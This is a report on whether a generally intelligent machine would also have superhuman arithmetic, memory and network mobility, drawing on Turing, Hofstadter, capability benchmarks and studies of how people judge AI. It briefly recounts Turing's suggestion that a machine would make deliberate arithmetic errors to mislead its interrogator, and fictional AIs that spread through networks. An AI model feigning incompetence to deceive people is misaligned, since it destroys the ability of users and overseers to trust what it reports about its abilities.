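# Does general intelligence imply superhuman arithmetic? Whether machine abilities arrive together

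## What exactly is being asked?

General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including new ones. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to build machines with that ability since the field began in the 1950s. People who picture such a machine usually imagine that it also multiplies long numbers instantly, remembers everything perfectly and moves freely through computer networks. This is a natural assumption, since ordinary computers already calculate and store data very well, and a thinking machine would presumably be some kind of computer. The question is whether a machine with general intelligence would necessarily have these other abilities too.

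Arithmetic gives the clearest case. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone alive. It is superhuman at arithmetic, meaning better than the best people at that task, but it understands nothing. An intelligent adult can plan a house move, follow an argument and learn a new job, and may still want pencil and paper for 47 × 86. One ability can therefore exist without much of the other, and the question is whether a machine that understands must also be good at arithmetic.

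"Arithmetic" here means exact operations on explicit numbers, of the kind children practise at school. It does not cover mathematics as a whole, where much of the work is finding proofs. It also excludes what the nervous system does when someone throws a ball through a hoop, which could be called calculation but gives the thrower no numbers to report. This narrow definition is useful because every answer is plainly right or wrong. Memory and movement through networks raise the same sort of question, but the evidence is messier.

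### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a thinking machine would be brilliant at sums could mean any of three things.

The conceptual claim is that the word "intelligence" covers fast calculation, so that a mind slow at arithmetic would to that extent fall short of being intelligent. A coherent description of a generally intelligent being with poor arithmetic would refute this claim, even if no one ever built such a being. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) noted that people once regarded memory and numerical tasks as defining features of human intelligence, and that some intelligence tests still include them. They concluded that because these tasks are trivial for a machine, they do not seem to test its intelligence in any meaningful sense. That is a reason to think that skill at arithmetic is not *sufficient* for intelligence, but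 the conceptual claim is that it is *necessary*, which takes a separate argument.

The engineering claim is that an intelligent program would automatically inherit the abilities of the computer it runs on. It concerns the substrate, the physical machinery that a mind runs on, such as neurons or computer chips. The argument is that a chip multiplies exactly and very fast, and the program consists only of the chip's operations, so the program must be able to multiply too, without anyone teaching it arithmetic or connecting it to a calculator. A spreadsheet comes close to this, because it passes its numbers almost directly to the processor. But a word processor runs on the same chip, and it can't add up the figures in a letter unless a programmer has written a feature for that. Whether an intelligent program would be more like the spreadsheet or the word processor depends on how it works inside.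 The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that it would not inherit the chip's abilities.

The forecast is that the first generally intelligent machines will have all of these abilities, for whatever reason. For example, engineers may simply add fast arithmetic because it is useful and takes little computation.

The forecast could come true even if the conceptual claim is false, as the example of car radios shows. A car doesn't need a radio to be a car, and engines don't produce radios as a by-product. But someone who predicted in the 1920s that ordinary cars would one day have radios would have been right, because buyers wanted them and manufacturers could easily fit them. Similarly, a generally intelligent machine might have superhuman arithmetic because people want it and developers can easily add it.

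If the conceptual claim were true, the forecast would hold for arithmetic, since no machine would count as generally intelligent until it calculated fast. If the engineering claim were true, the forecast would also hold, provided that the first generally intelligent machines run on ordinary computers. But refuting both claims would not refute the forecast, because there might be other reasons to believe it. People can therefore easily argue past each other. Suppose one person says that a mind could understand the world and be hopeless at long division, and another replies that anybody can attach a calculator. Both may be right, because the first is attacking the conceptual claim and the second is defending the forecast.

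The forecast also covers several abilities, and it could be right about arithmetic but wrong about perfect memory or travel through networks. And it needs some idea of when a machine counts as generally intelligent.

### General intelligence as breadth

Legg and Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for.

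Under Legg and Hutter's definition, arithmetic matters to the extent that goals require it. A being that cannot add will do badly in an environment where it must total invoices, which lowers its measured intelligence, but it may compensate by doing well in other environments. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but deny that it requires any specific set of them. It could even arise from capacities that humans lack.

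Chollet's definition gives even less weight to skill at any single task. He points out that when a person plays chess well, observers can safely infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine whose designers supplied the skill. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, they can make it as skilled as they like at one task without making it any better at learning another. By the same reasoning, any intelligence reflected in a pocket calculator's multiplication belongs to the engineers who designed the circuit. Chollet would be impressed by a machine that learned arithmetic from little instruction, along with many other unfamiliar skills.

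Researchers have not settled this disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes Chollet's approach as rejecting the assumption, shared by rival approaches, that intelligence is a quantity of performance. According to the paper, definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass. It also finds that Chollet's definition, which he turned into a test made of abstract visual puzzles, can be so narrow that the test measures a knack for those puzzles.

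Both definitions nonetheless make general intelligence a matter of breadth, which comes in degrees. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, observe that even the simplest entity that uses information to reach goals succeeds in some environments, and that no finite entity succeeds in all of them. Humans, for example, fail almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and they cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single line, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. Equally plausible weightings will rank the same two systems in opposite orders. This doubt may be overstated if abilities tend to rise and fall together, which researchers can measure.

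A capability profile avoids the problem of weights, at least to begin with. It is a list of a system's levels at many separate abilities, usually in comparison with people. A pocket calculator's profile has one towering column for arithmetic and next to nothing anywhere else. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, drew up a much fuller profile for two language models from the company OpenAI. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition and gave each a maximum of ten points. Full marks on all ten would mean matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult. Four of the ten, with the totals, came out like this:

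| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical ability (of 10) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (of 10) | 0 | 7 |
| Long-term memory storage (of 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Speed at simple tasks (of 10) | 3 | 3 |
| All ten abilities (of 100) | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have overtaken both of these, so the scores are out of date. They still show an uneven profile, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

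Arithmetic counts for little in this scheme. Quick, accurate basic arithmetic, such as 9 × 10 × 11, earns one point in a hundred, with speed judged against the average well-educated adult. A machine a million times faster gets the same point. Slower arithmetic, including word problems about pens and prices, earns two more points under mathematical ability. GPT-4 earned all three points but none for reasoning about new problems.

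A machine with no arithmetic at all would therefore lose at least those three points, and probably more, since algebra and probability depend on arithmetic. But this falls far short of making superhuman calculation part of general intelligence. The weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit, and others could be reasonable. They also warn against trusting the total. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

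### Language models, and how researchers test them

Much of the evidence about whether machine abilities arrive together comes from language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network consists of layers of simple connected units that loosely resemble neurons. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train the network by showing it vast numbers of examples and adjusting the weights whenever it makes mistakes. Programmers do not write the model's skills in by hand, so it can multiply without outside help only if training has produced weights that let it do so.

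The model handles text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits, so a long number can reach the model in several pieces. To write an answer, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The chips running the model carry out an enormous number of multiplications for every token. The engineering claim is, in effect, that the model could somehow use these operations when a user asks it to multiply numbers.

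Suppose a user asks a model for 47 × 86. The model may give 4,042 straight away, in which case the answer comes from the weights alone. Or it may first write out intermediate steps (47 × 80 is 3,760, 47 × 6 is 282, and together they make 4,042). This is written reasoning, which researchers also call chain of thought. The steps become part of the text the model uses to compute what follows, so they help it much as written figures help a person who cannot hold them all in mind.

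Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that responded immediately gave the answer "sugar cube" and then defended it line by line. A model that reasoned in writing considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and chose the beans. Written reasoning uses more computing power when the model is used, and some chains of thought are repetitive or irrelevant.

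The model can also make a tool call, which is a written request to run another program, such as a calculator. The software around the model runs that program and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Bengio and colleagues call additional software of this kind "scaffolding" and give a calculator app as an example. They also distinguish a *model* from a *system*, which combines one or more models with other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, with its chat window and web access, is a system. The answer to "Can it multiply?" may therefore differ between the model on its own, the model with room to write, and the system with a calculator attached.

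Researchers usually measure such abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known correct answers and a rule for scoring responses. An arithmetic benchmark might contain a thousand multiplication problems, scored by the number of correct answers. Chollet credits benchmarks with driving much of the progress in AI, because every team faces the same test and can easily repeat it. He adds that developers who optimise for one number tend to take shortcuts on everything it doesn't measure.

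There are other reasons to be careful with the scores. Some companies train their models on material very close to the test, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest countering this with reworded or newly written questions. Good test results also often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". The biggest problem for this report's question is probably the one in Chollet's chess example. An examiner can infer a good deal about a person's other abilities from a high score in one area, but may be able to infer much less about a machine's.

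The rest of this report starts with why people suppose that a thinking machine would calculate instantly and move freely through networks. It then covers the engineering claim, along with Hofstadter's argument about what a mind could inherit from its substrate. The evidence on whether intelligence and arithmetic skill go together comes next, first from humans and then from language models. The next topics are the objection that a machine can simply use a calculator and the separate question of whether software can spread across networks because it is software. The report ends with whether the abilities of AI systems rise together, what "human-level" can mean if they do not, and how far the evidence supports the three claims.

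## Why do people expect a thinking machine to calculate instantly and travel through networks?

People usually pick up this expectation from experience and stories rather than by argument. Ordinary computers are good at arithmetic, and people who are skilled at one mental task are often skilled at others. These influences explain different parts of the expectation, and some are better reasons for holding it than others.

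### Computers as calculators

People imagined intelligent machines long before they had computers, and the early ones did no arithmetic. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces the idea back to Homer's *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with intelligence, voice and strength. Medieval rumour credited the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste with a bronze head that could answer any question. Two legends are weak evidence, but they fit the guess that people came to expect arithmetic from intelligent machines only once real machines were doing it. The word "computer" used to mean a person who calculated for a living.

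The idea of a machine spread across a network is older than computer networks. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", written before electronic computers existed, all of humanity depends on a single worldwide system.

Almost everyone has used a computer that adds without mistakes, so it seems safe to assume that the next computer will too, even if it also thinks. This inference is sound for machines running ordinary software. The engineering claim is that it also holds for a mind running on the same hardware, and that claim needs a separate argument.

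However, people make this inference in only one direction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) use the calculator as an example of a machine that is very unlike a person but causes no confusion. People rely on it without hesitation, so they already accept a machine that does arithmetic without understanding. They find it odd when a machine understands but can't do arithmetic, perhaps because they had never encountered one until recently.

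### How fiction combines the abilities

In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer called Mike runs the telephones and much else in a lunar colony, and becomes conscious as the authorities add more hardware. He befriends a repairman, collects jokes and helps to plan a revolution. The Royal Society notes that he runs on a mainframe (a large central computer) but can present himself as several people, male and female. Movement between computers is more central to Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977). A student writes a program to break into other computers over telephone lines, and it spreads and becomes conscious.

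Similar characters in film and television are much more famous. The table compares Mike with Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*; Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator* (1984); the Puppet Master, a program in the animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995); and Samantha, the talking operating system in *Her* (2013).

| Character | Personality | Calculation | Memory | Networks | What it lacks |
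|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike | Playful, lonely | Works out the odds of a revolution and the paths of rocks thrown at the Earth | Keeps the rebels' secret files | Stays in one computer but acts through the telephones | Company, and a sure sense of what is funny |
| Data | Polite, curious | 60 trillion operations a second | 800 quadrillion bits | Stays in one humanlike body | Emotions |
| Skynet | Almost none | Decides humanity's fate "in a microsecond" | Not shown | Built into the defence network | Any regard for people |
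| Puppet Master | Calm, argumentative | Breaks into computers and computerised brains | Plants false memories in people | Moves freely | Death, and offspring that differ from it |
| Samantha | Warm, funny | Reads a book of names in two hundredths of a second | Sorts years of old emails in moments | Talks with 8,316 people at once | A body |

None of the five characters is slow. When one lacks something, it is usually a feeling, a relationship or a body, and never the ability to multiply. The stories agree much less about networks. Data can only be in one place at a time, like any human crew member, while Mike reaches out through the telephones without leaving his mainframe. I chose these five works because people remember them, so they are not a representative sample.

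These five characters are famous rather than representative. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* draws on 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, people hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and they hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant. Control over the machine links each hope to its fear. Arithmetic is not among the hopes or the fears, which suggests that fast calculation is usually a background detail.

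### What plots need

The Royal Society gives three reasons why fictional machines resemble people. People believe humans are the most intelligent animals, so a human is the obvious model for any other intelligent being. Fictional machines also tend to do human jobs, as the golden attendants did. Finally, film and television need bodies on screen, preferably ones that actors can play. In a lecture, Dihal added that AI would need humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes for it, and that these qualities would also leave it free to refuse.

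The traits other than personality probably have dramatic uses too, although this is an interpretation and the Royal Society did not measure it. A character who looks and talks like a person needs some sign of being a machine, and an instant calculation provides one in a single line of dialogue. Poor arithmetic would be of little use to a writer outside comedy. Movement through networks lets a character without a body act at a distance and makes the character hard to switch off. A character that lacks an emotion or a body has something to want.

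Commercial pressure then keeps the pattern going. The Royal Society quotes the film director Lana Wachowski complaining that studios approve films based on past films, and notes that British news outlets often illustrate stories about AI safety with the Terminator. Stories also need conflict, which favours powerful machines over mediocre ones.

Film writers decide what their thinking machines can do, and many of them have seen earlier films. So even if a hundred films show such machines calculating instantly, they are not a hundred observations of real machines.

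### Stories that separate the abilities

Stanisław Lem's 1960s comic story "Trurl's Machine" separates abilities that people expect a thinking machine to have together. An inventor builds a thinking machine eight storeys high and asks it for two plus two. It answers seven. When he and a friend insist on four, the machine loses its temper, tears itself from its foundations and chases them into the mountains, still demanding that they agree. It can talk, take offence and pursue a grudge, but it can't add. The friend calls it the stupidest thinking machine in the world, so he evidently holds something like the conceptual claim.

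Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about digital beings that a company sells as pets. The Royal Society singles it out because their virtual bodies, and the robot bodies they sometimes borrow, look like animals rather than people. Their abilities are just as unusual. They learn to talk and reason over years of patient human care, and attempts to raise them quickly without human company go badly. They also cannot move freely through the internet. They depend on one software platform, and when it falls out of use, their owners face a large bill for moving them to another.

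Some characters in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) are "Copies", or whole-brain emulations. These are computer simulations of particular brains, detailed enough to think as those brains do. Computing power is expensive, so Copies run slower than biological people, and poor Copies run slower still.

These stories are no better evidence about real machines than *The Terminator*, since Chiang and Egan also decided what their characters could do. But a story can show that a combination of abilities is conceivable, which is enough to challenge the conceptual claim. Egan's readers do not see in a slow but intelligent simulated person the kind of contradiction they would see in a married bachelor.

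This argument is limited because a story can hide a contradiction by leaving out details, as many time-travel stories do. Lem's machine is a doubtful example because a reader may agree with the friend that it isn't intelligent. Egan's Copies are more convincing because they have the minds of ordinary adults, who already combine intelligence with slow arithmetic. The argument is also limited because no story is evidence for or against the forecast.

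### What people infer from a machine's successes

Experience with other people gives a more reasonable basis for the expectation. Someone who can do university economics can nearly always do simple sums, so it is natural to assume the same of a machine. Several experiments have tested how people make such inferences.

For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues recruited 203 online workers in the United States. Each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so anyone judging by results alone should have rated the two alike.

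Participants who never saw their partner's results expected an AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback narrowed this gap but did not close it. Participants also expected an AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after seeing results to the contrary. They noticed some strengths and weaknesses, so they were not treating the AI as having a single ability. Still, they did more than carry over a pattern from people to machines, since they expected the machine's scores to be more closely linked. The experiment used one kind of task in January 2023, when few people had much experience with language models.

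Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They call the rule people follow in making these predictions the "human generalization function". A participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

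For most random pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected in arithmetic. People therefore do not assume that all abilities come together. They generalise between subjects that seem related, and a wrong answer tends to shift their expectations more than a right one.

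Some of these reasonable-looking inferences failed. In one example, the language model Llama-2 70B correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem about saving and spending. People who saw this became more confident that it could also evaluate a string of additions and multiplications of small numbers, but it got the answer wrong. Llama-2 is an old model, and newer ones would probably not make this mistake.

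Vafa and colleagues also compared how well eight models' performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched best when wrongly trusting an answer did no more harm than wrongly rejecting one. It matched worst when misplaced trust was very harmful, because its successes made people overconfident. The differences between models were small in the second case, and the researchers used a statistical model of people's beliefs instead of asking people about each model directly.

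### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a reason for these mistakes, which they call human projection. Their theory has two parts. People sum up a machine's ability in a subject as a single number, and they judge how hard a task is for the machine partly by how hard it is for people:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

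Here λ (lambda) runs from 0, for someone who judges the machine on its own terms, to 1, for someone who treats it exactly like a person. If λ is above 0, the person takes failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability and success on a hard one as a sign of high ability. Examiners interpret students' test results this way, and it works for students.

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to human participants and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but ChatGPT was about as likely to fail a problem that people found easy as one they found hard. The researchers then asked 911 other participants to predict ChatGPT's answers, and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people, with a decline about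 half as steep as the one predicted for a person, although ChatGPT's actual decline was close to zero. They also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

If ability is a single quantity, a machine that beats people at one task should beat them at the next one too. Dreyfuss and Raux predicted that people who reason this way would tend to use AI for everything or nothing. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so it was best to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers in a humanlike way, 34% of participants ended up using it for both kinds. When it was presented as a "black box" with no human touches, only 15% did. Each group had just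 under 60 people, which is small, but the result suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to assume wrongly that an AI that is better at hard problems is also better at easy ones.

People who see a machine handle economics expect it to manage simple sums because they project human abilities onto it, and humans find simple sums easier than economics. Projection doesn't explain why they also expect it to multiply eight-digit numbers instantly, which humans find extremely hard. That expectation presumably comes from calculators and films.

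### Later experiments

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support some of this. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) covers choices rather than abilities, but it reports a similar pattern. People's predictions of what the model GPT-4o would choose were closer to humans' choices than to the model's.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied whether people's beliefs about an AI carry over between dissimilar tasks. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. A participant who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, since the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the next. But participants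 couldn't have known that in advance, and some carry-over would be sensible if real systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others.

Anthis and colleagues did not find the effect they expected. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. There was no significant difference between bids after mistakes on easy diagrams (23 cents) and on hard ones (25 cents). On a separate questionnaire, mistakes on easy diagrams lowered participants' expectations of how useful AI would be slightly more than mistakes on hard ones.

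This result is hard to reconcile with Dreyfuss and Raux's, but does not refute it. The diagrams ranged only from three boxes to seven, so the easy ones may not have seemed much easier, and bidding for a tool differs from making a prediction about a particular problem. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine with uneven abilities as long as they can learn where it fails. Calculators are an obvious example, since people know what they can't do.

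## Would a mind running on a computer inherit the computer's speed at sums?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. In Turing's sample exchanges, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and, when asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621.

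The right answer is 105721. The witness forgot to carry a one from the tens column to the hundreds, as schoolchildren often do. Turing doesn't mention the mistake or say whether this witness is the person or the machine. Three pages later, he explains how digital computers work and gives multiplying 3540675445 by 7076345687 as an example of a single operation. So if the witness is a machine, it may spend half a minute getting a five-digit addition wrong while running on hardware that multiplies ten-digit numbers in one step.

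### How an accurate machine can give wrong answers

Turing's simplest explanation for why a machine might get sums wrong is that it is pretending. He considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask any machine by setting it sums, because of its "deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine programmed for the imitation game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. (A man pretending to be a machine, he adds, would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.) He still assumes that the machine can add perfectly well.

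He then suggests that the objection confuses two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion happens when a machine's output states something false, such as "0 = 1". A machine with no faults can still make errors of conclusion. For example, it might generalise from past cases, and any such method sometimes leads to false results.

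This weakens the engineering claim more than the deliberate mistakes do. Suppose a program answers addition problems by recalling similar ones and guessing. The guess may be wrong even if the chip carries out every instruction correctly, because the chip's reliability guarantees only that the program will follow its method, which may be a poor one.

Another of Turing's examples applies here, though he used it for a different purpose. A differential analyser was a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities, so its answers were slightly inexact. A digital computer could imitate one convincingly. When asked for the value of pi, it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, even though its hardware could calculate pi to many more places. Turing called digital computers universal because one with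 enough memory and the right program can mimic any machine that moves between definite states, including machines that are bad at arithmetic.

Near the end of the paper, Turing proposes building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. He says learned processes never produce a completely certain result, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them. A taught machine would therefore make human-looking mistakes without anyone programming them in. (In the printed text, human fallibility is "omitted" from such a machine, which is presumably a slip, since the next sentence gives a reason to expect the opposite.) Turing asks readers to reconcile this with his earlier remarks about mistakes, but doesn't do it for them. The two accounts differ because a machine that fakes its errors can do accurate arithmetic, while one that learned to add from a teacher may not be able to.

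### Hofstadter's argument from levels

Hofstadter asked this question in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how meaning and minds could arise from simple parts that have neither. Towards the end, he gives speculative answers to ten questions about AI. One is whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast, and he answers "Perhaps not."

His reasoning depends on the difference between a mind's substrate and its concept level, which is the level at which it handles ideas. (Hofstadter calls this the "symbol level".) He doesn't number his steps, but they go roughly like this:

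1. The substrate calculates fast. Neurons and chips both carry out huge numbers of operations every second.
2. Thinking happens at the concept level, among ideas such as "grocery bill" and "two".
3. A level can use only the operations that are open to it. Nobody can load the prices on a grocery bill into their own neurons and read off the total.
4. So speed in the substrate does not by itself give speed at the concept level.

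Hofstadter also gives a reason to expect the concept level to be slow. A chip stores the number 2 as a couple of binary digits, but for a person "2" is also a word that sounds like "too", the dots on a domino, a pair, a shape on paper, an even number and much else. Hofstadter thinks an intelligent program would need a similarly rich concept, and that carrying all of it through a calculation would slow the program down. He concludes that a machine able to pass Turing's test may well add as slowly as people do, for similar reasons.

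Two years later, in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, Hofstadter (1981) had three students argue about whether a simulation of thought would be thought. Their discussion helps explain the idea of levels. Chris, a physics student, points out that a simulated hurricane leaves the machine room dry. Sandy, a philosophy student, replies that Chris is looking at the wrong level. Any rain falls on the simulated people, and an observer would have to look for it in the structures in the computer's memory instead of on the floor. The separation presumably works in the other direction too, so the simulated people would not be able to use the computer's arithmetic.

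Adapting a remark by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sandy also argues that describing a cash register as spinning its gears doesn't rule out that it calculates. If it did, the register wouldn't really spin its gears either, since it only obeys the laws of physics, and people wouldn't calculate, since they only fire neurons. Sandy finds this absurd. Similar reasoning underlies the engineering claim that a program must share the chip's skills because it consists "only" of the chip's operations. The program does consist of those operations, but its skills depend on how they fit together.

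Making a computer reproduce human mistakes in arithmetic is much harder than making it add correctly. In the dialogue, Sandy also jokes that if real calculation has to be like a schoolchild's, programmers will need to write a very complicated program to achieve it. The program will sometimes get careless, scrawl illegibly and doodle on its paper, and it will be no more reliable than a shop clerk adding up a bill.

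### Learning arithmetic by a roundabout route

The way people learn arithmetic is another reason to doubt that a mind running on a computer would inherit the computer's speed at sums. A hobbyist can build a simple electronic adder in a weekend, but children take years to learn addition, and as adults they still do it slowly and make mistakes. This is probably not due to neurons as such. People seem to build arithmetic out of skills they already have, especially recognising patterns and remembering phrases, rather than using a mechanism designed for it, as an adder does. Someone who knows that seven eights are fifty-six is usually recalling a form of words. Someone who works out 47 × 86 is combining several such recollections while trying to remember the intermediate results.

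A machine that learns could end up in a similar position. If it learns language or vision before arithmetic, it will tend to build arithmetic out of what it has already learned. The result may work, but slowly and with occasional mistakes, and nothing in the training connects it to the adder on the chip.

This argument assumes less than Hofstadter's, because it requires only that learning systems reuse what they have, not that intelligence requires rich concepts. But it is more fragile, because it depends on what the machine learns, in what order, and how much it practises. A machine that did millions of sums from the start might find an efficient method, and a developer who cared about sums could arrange for that. Researchers can check whether learning systems arrive at odd methods by looking inside language models, as a later section discusses.

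### The emulated adult

Whole-brain emulation is the clearest case because we don't have to guess how the artificial mind works. If the original brain needed half a minute for Turing's sum, the emulation will need half a minute too.

Nobody knows how much computing an emulation would take. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, found published estimates for replicating the brain's relevant activities that ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. FLOPS are floating-point operations per second, such as additions and multiplications of numbers that may have fractional parts. The survey includes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the requirements at different levels of biological detail. Participants in their workshop considered three of these levels the most plausible. The last column below multiplies each figure by 30 seconds.

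| What the computer simulates | Operations per second | Operations during one 30-second sum |
|---|---|---|
| The firing of every neuron | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Electrical activity in each small part of every neuron | 10²² | 3 × 10²³ |
| The same, with the chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Even at the least demanding level of emulation, the computer performs thirty billion billion operations while the emulated person adds two numbers, and the person may still get the sum wrong. Those operations update the simulated neurons. Except by coincidence, none of them adds 34957 to 70764, and the emulated person has no more access to them than anyone else has to the chemistry of their own brain.

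However, the emulated person does get speed from the hardware. If the computer can run the simulation a thousand times faster than real time, the person does all their thinking a thousand times faster, including arithmetic. The 30-second sum takes three hundredths of a second by an outside clock, which is faster than any human calculator. The person could also repeat the sum a hundred times in three seconds and take the most common answer, which would catch most careless slips. Turing already thought that the parts of the machines of his day that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, although he wanted to use the difference to cover losses of speed elsewhere.

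Hofstadter's conclusion therefore needs a qualification. A faster substrate does make the concept level faster, but it speeds up every kind of thought by the same factor, so the mind gets no better at arithmetic relative to its other abilities. A modern chip adds two numbers in roughly a billionth of a second, and an emulation would have to run about thirty billion times faster than real time to add as fast as the chip it runs on. Early emulations might run only at the pace of a biological brain or more slowly, like the Copies in Egan's novel.

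An emulation is enough to refute the engineering claim if that claim covers every mind on every computer. But an emulation inherits human weaknesses because its makers set out to copy a human, so it is weak evidence about minds that engineers design differently.

### How slow is the concept level in people?

Hofstadter's comparison with people assumes a large gap between what a person's brain does and what the person can do deliberately. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) tried to measure a similar gap. They estimate that human behaviour handles about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options.

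*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the smaller number as the rate at which a person settles what the outcome of a task will be. For typing, researchers can estimate it from the number of characters per second and how unpredictable each character is. English text is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit, so an expert who types ten characters a second produces about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing, because the text stays the same. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Zheng and Meister averaged over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. They calculated the larger number by multiplying the 6 million cone cells in one eye by about 270 bits per second per cell.

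These figures allow a rough check on Turing's witness. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so at 10 bits per second a person needs a little over three seconds to take in two five-digit numbers and about two more to give the answer. That leaves about 25 seconds of the pause for carrying and keeping track. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the classic limit of about seven items in working memory at once, which may account for much of that time. The same paper reports Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

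*The restless brain* describes a similar reduction in the visual system. About 10 billion bits per second reach the retina, about a million leave the eye through the optic nerve, and about ten thousand reach the visual cortex. Estimates for conscious awareness are 100 bits per second or less, which is at most ten times Zheng and Meister's figure and still a tiny fraction of what enters the eye.

The contrast is real, though the ratio of a hundred million to one probably exaggerates it. The number for the senses counts everything the cones register, while the number for behaviour counts only what changes the outcome of a task. A camera and the person choosing what to photograph would show much the same ratio. The "operations" in the estimates for the brain are what a computer would have to do to imitate the neurons, not sums that the neurons do themselves. A chip contains circuits that add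 numbers, and no neuron is known to contain anything of the kind. This is a serious weakness in Hofstadter's analogy, because an artificial mind with access to its chip would find an adder to use, while a person with access to their own neurons would not.

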